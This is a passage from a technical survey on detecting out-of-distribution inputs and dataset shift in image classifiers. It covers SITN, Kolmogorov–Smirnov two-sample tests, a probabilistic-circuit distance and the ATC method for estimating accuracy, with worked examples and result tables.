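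*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses a similar example about breeds to criticize likelihood, and argues that typicality has very similar problems. Researchers still use the single-image version. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) calls this the most difficult setting and reports large gains from a better generative model on OOD sets that include house numbers. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies typicality to language models by learning what safe prompts look like and treating departures as risky, but says earlier typicality tests still struggle with high-dimensional data.

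According to Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, researchers have widely replicated the likelihood failure but disagree about its cause, with some blaming errors in the fitted model and others the influence of low-level image features.

Bomatter and colleagues avoid the likelihood by turning one image into a batch of numbers. They train a continuous normalising flow, a network that transforms random noise into images along a reversible path. Run backwards, it turns an image into 3,072 noise values, which for an ID image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their detector, SITN, checks two things:

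- whether the values follow the normal curve, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares their sorted order with the one expected;
- whether neighbouring values are related, using the spread of the power spectrum (the strength of each frequency in the sequence) divided by its mean. The ratio is 1 for pure noise and higher for patterned values.

It converts both results to percentiles on ID images and takes the larger.

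The likelihood of the noise depends only on its sum of squares, so it misses both kinds of abnormality. If all 3,072 values were +1 or −1, the sum of squares would equal its expected value, but the values would fail the first check. A true normal sample sorted from lowest to highest would pass the first check and fail the second. An OOD image could still pass both checks, since they test only two consequences of independent normal noise.

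Bomatter and colleagues report that SITN consistently beats likelihood and single-image typicality on pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, house numbers and celebrity faces. They shrank the larger images because the choice of which images to resize can determine the result. An earlier detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 99.9% when its creators enlarged the smaller images and 50.2% when they shrank the larger ones.

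### Comparing two samples

The typicality test reduces each image to one likelihood. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) instead compares many features of a new batch with those of held-out in-distribution images, and doesn't need a generative model.

1. **Reduce.** They convert each image to a short list of numbers, such as the classifier's softmax probabilities or the 32 values that an autoencoder (a network that compresses images) produces. An autoencoder with random, untrained weights worked too.
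2. **Test.** For each number on the list, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples, $\sup_z|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|$, and gives a p-value. Alternatively, a kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy compares the complete lists at once.
3. **Correct.** They apply the Bonferroni correction to the separate tests. With ten softmax probabilities, they report a shift only if the smallest p-value is below $0.05/10=0.005$.

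The simulated shifts to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 added noise, rotated or moved images, removed images of one class, or made adversarial changes. The table gives the share of shifts that each combination detected, by the number of new images.

| Reduction and test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
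| Predicted labels only, chi-squared test | 3% | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, kernel test | 20% | 40% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell new images from old | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The first two rows are close to a direct comparison of graded and thresholded evidence, because a predicted label keeps only the most probable class from the softmax probabilities. Tests on the labels needed 1,000 images to detect as many shifts as tests on the probabilities detected with 50. The two rows also use different statistical tests, so the loss of grading may not explain the entire gap.

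The best reduction depended on the shift. These are detection rates with 100 and 1,000 images for the two strongest combinations:

| Shift | Softmax, 100 | Softmax, 1,000 | Autoencoder, 100 | Autoencoder, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 70% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 27% | 40% |
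| Images missing from one class | 7% | 40% | 13% | 30% |

Softmax probabilities have the clearest advantage on adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to alter the classifier's output. The autoencoder is slightly better at detecting strong noise, which changes the pixels directly.

Testing several features also avoids a weakness of the typicality test. Suppose ID inputs have two independent on/off features, each on 80% of the time. In a new batch, the first feature is always on and the second is on 60% of the time. ID inputs and the new batch both average 1.6 features on per input, so their average log-likelihood is the same. The typicality test therefore can't detect the change at any batch size, but separate tests of the two features can.

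Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do something similar within one generative model. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution from sums and products of simpler ones, and each node gives the probability of some subset of the variables. They collect the probabilities at many nodes into a vector $L(x)$ and measure how far its average over a batch of $T$ inputs lies from the average $\mu_P$ that the circuit predicts:

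$$\Delta_T=\left\lVert\mu_P-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(x^{(t)})\right\rVert$$

In the example, the expected probability at each feature's node is $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. The new batch averages 0.80 and 0.56, a distance of 0.17 from the expected values. The circuit gives $\mu_P$ and the usual variation exactly, so the test needs no held-out ID data, unlike the method of Rabanser and colleagues. Bhumika K and colleagues report that the test detects OOD batches better than likelihood, typicality and kernel tests on tabular data and handwritten digits. So far the method covers only discrete variables, and two different distributions can have a distance of zero if their averages match at every chosen node.

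### Small shifts and rare outliers

Averaging scores over inputs dilutes novelty that appears in only a few of them, just as summing over units does for novelty in only a few units. If only a share $\pi$ of the inputs shifts, the average moves $\pi$ times as far as it would if they all shifted, and the test needs about $1/\pi^2$ times as many inputs to detect the change. For example, it needs about 100 times as many if 10% of the inputs shift.

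Rabanser and colleagues measured this dilution. With 50 images, the softmax test detected 61% of shifts that affected every image and 24% of those that affected one image in ten. With 1,000 images, it still detected only 54% of the shifts that affected one image in ten, and they suggest outlier detection for such cases. The gains from a larger batch also depend on the inputs being independent, which successive frames from one camera are not. Rabanser and colleagues leave that setting to future work.

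A significant result for a batch doesn't identify which inputs are unfamiliar. Rabanser and colleagues partly work around this by training a classifier to separate new images from old and showing a user the images it most confidently classifies as new. These images illustrate what changed, but their ranking doesn't establish that any one of them is OOD. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values of individual inputs does produce a list of suspected OOD inputs, but it works only when those inputs are unusual on their own.

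Large batches also reveal harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues' method flagged the original split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. The difference did not noticeably hurt the classifier. A much larger shift, in which the new photographs showed familiar objects from the opposite side, did not either.

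### Estimating accuracy: a case for thresholding

Operators often care less about whether the data have shifted than about how many mistakes the classifier now makes. Labels for the new data would answer this directly, but they are expensive. A simple estimate of accuracy from $n$ unlabelled images is the average confidence (AC):

$$\text{AC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_k p_k(x_i)$$

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident images instead. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), chooses a threshold $t$ on labelled ID validation images so that the share above $t$ equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The estimate for new data is the share above the same threshold:

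$$\text{ATC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1\Big[\max_k p_k(x_i)>t\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten validation images correctly, and these are its confidences, sorted from high to low, on them and on ten new images:

- **Validation:** 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.85, 0.75
- **New:** 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.69

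Eight of the ten validation images score above a threshold of 0.9, matching the validation accuracy of 80%. Five of the ten new images exceed it, so ATC estimates 50% accuracy. Using the average confidence on the new images as the estimate gives 87%. A third method, difference of confidences (DOC), subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. Average confidence fell from 92.4% to 87%, so DOC estimates 74.6%. If the true accuracy is 50%, the last two estimates are far too high, because an overconfident network's confidence falls much less than its accuracy.

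The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. All the estimates use confidences after temperature scaling, which adjusts the softmax so that confidence matches accuracy on ID data. The last competing method, GDE, trains a second network and uses the rate at which the two networks disagree as its estimate of the error rate.

| Data and shift | AC | DOC | GDE | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
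| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, newly collected or restyled images | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 |
| 17 groups of animals, same subtypes | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 3.95 |
| 17 groups of animals, new subtypes | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 |

DOC is the fairest comparison for testing the threshold's effect, since both it and ATC use the maximum softmax probability and the validation accuracy. ATC has a lower error in every row, and a much lower one in most. Converting each confidence to a yes or no before pooling therefore helped here, although the pooled estimate is still graded. The threshold also corrects for overconfidence, because the labelled validation images determine its value. Without temperature scaling, the error on the ImageNet shifts was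 18.13 points for AC and only 3.88 for ATC.

ATC is least reliable when known classes contain new subtypes, such as a dog breed absent from the training data. On four such benchmarks its error ranged from 10 to 20 points, still lower than that of competing methods. It should do even worse on new classes. For example, it would count the bicycle with an MSP of 0.992 as a correct prediction, although any label the network gives the bicycle is wrong.

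Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy for every kind of shift. Suppose a classifier calls a vehicle a truck if it detects an open cargo bed, and it detects one in 90% of trucks and 30% of vans. With equal numbers of each, it detects a bed in 60% of images and is right 80% of the time. Later it detects a bed in 84% of images.

- If trucks now make up 90% of the vehicles and nothing else has changed, accuracy is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.7=88\%$.
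- If images with a detected bed are more common but still show a truck 75% of the time, and those without one still show a van 87.5% of the time, accuracy is $0.84\times0.75+0.16\times0.875=77\%$.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one. ATC assumes that the threshold that matches accuracy on ID data will also match it on new data. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature whose correlation with the label changes. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.
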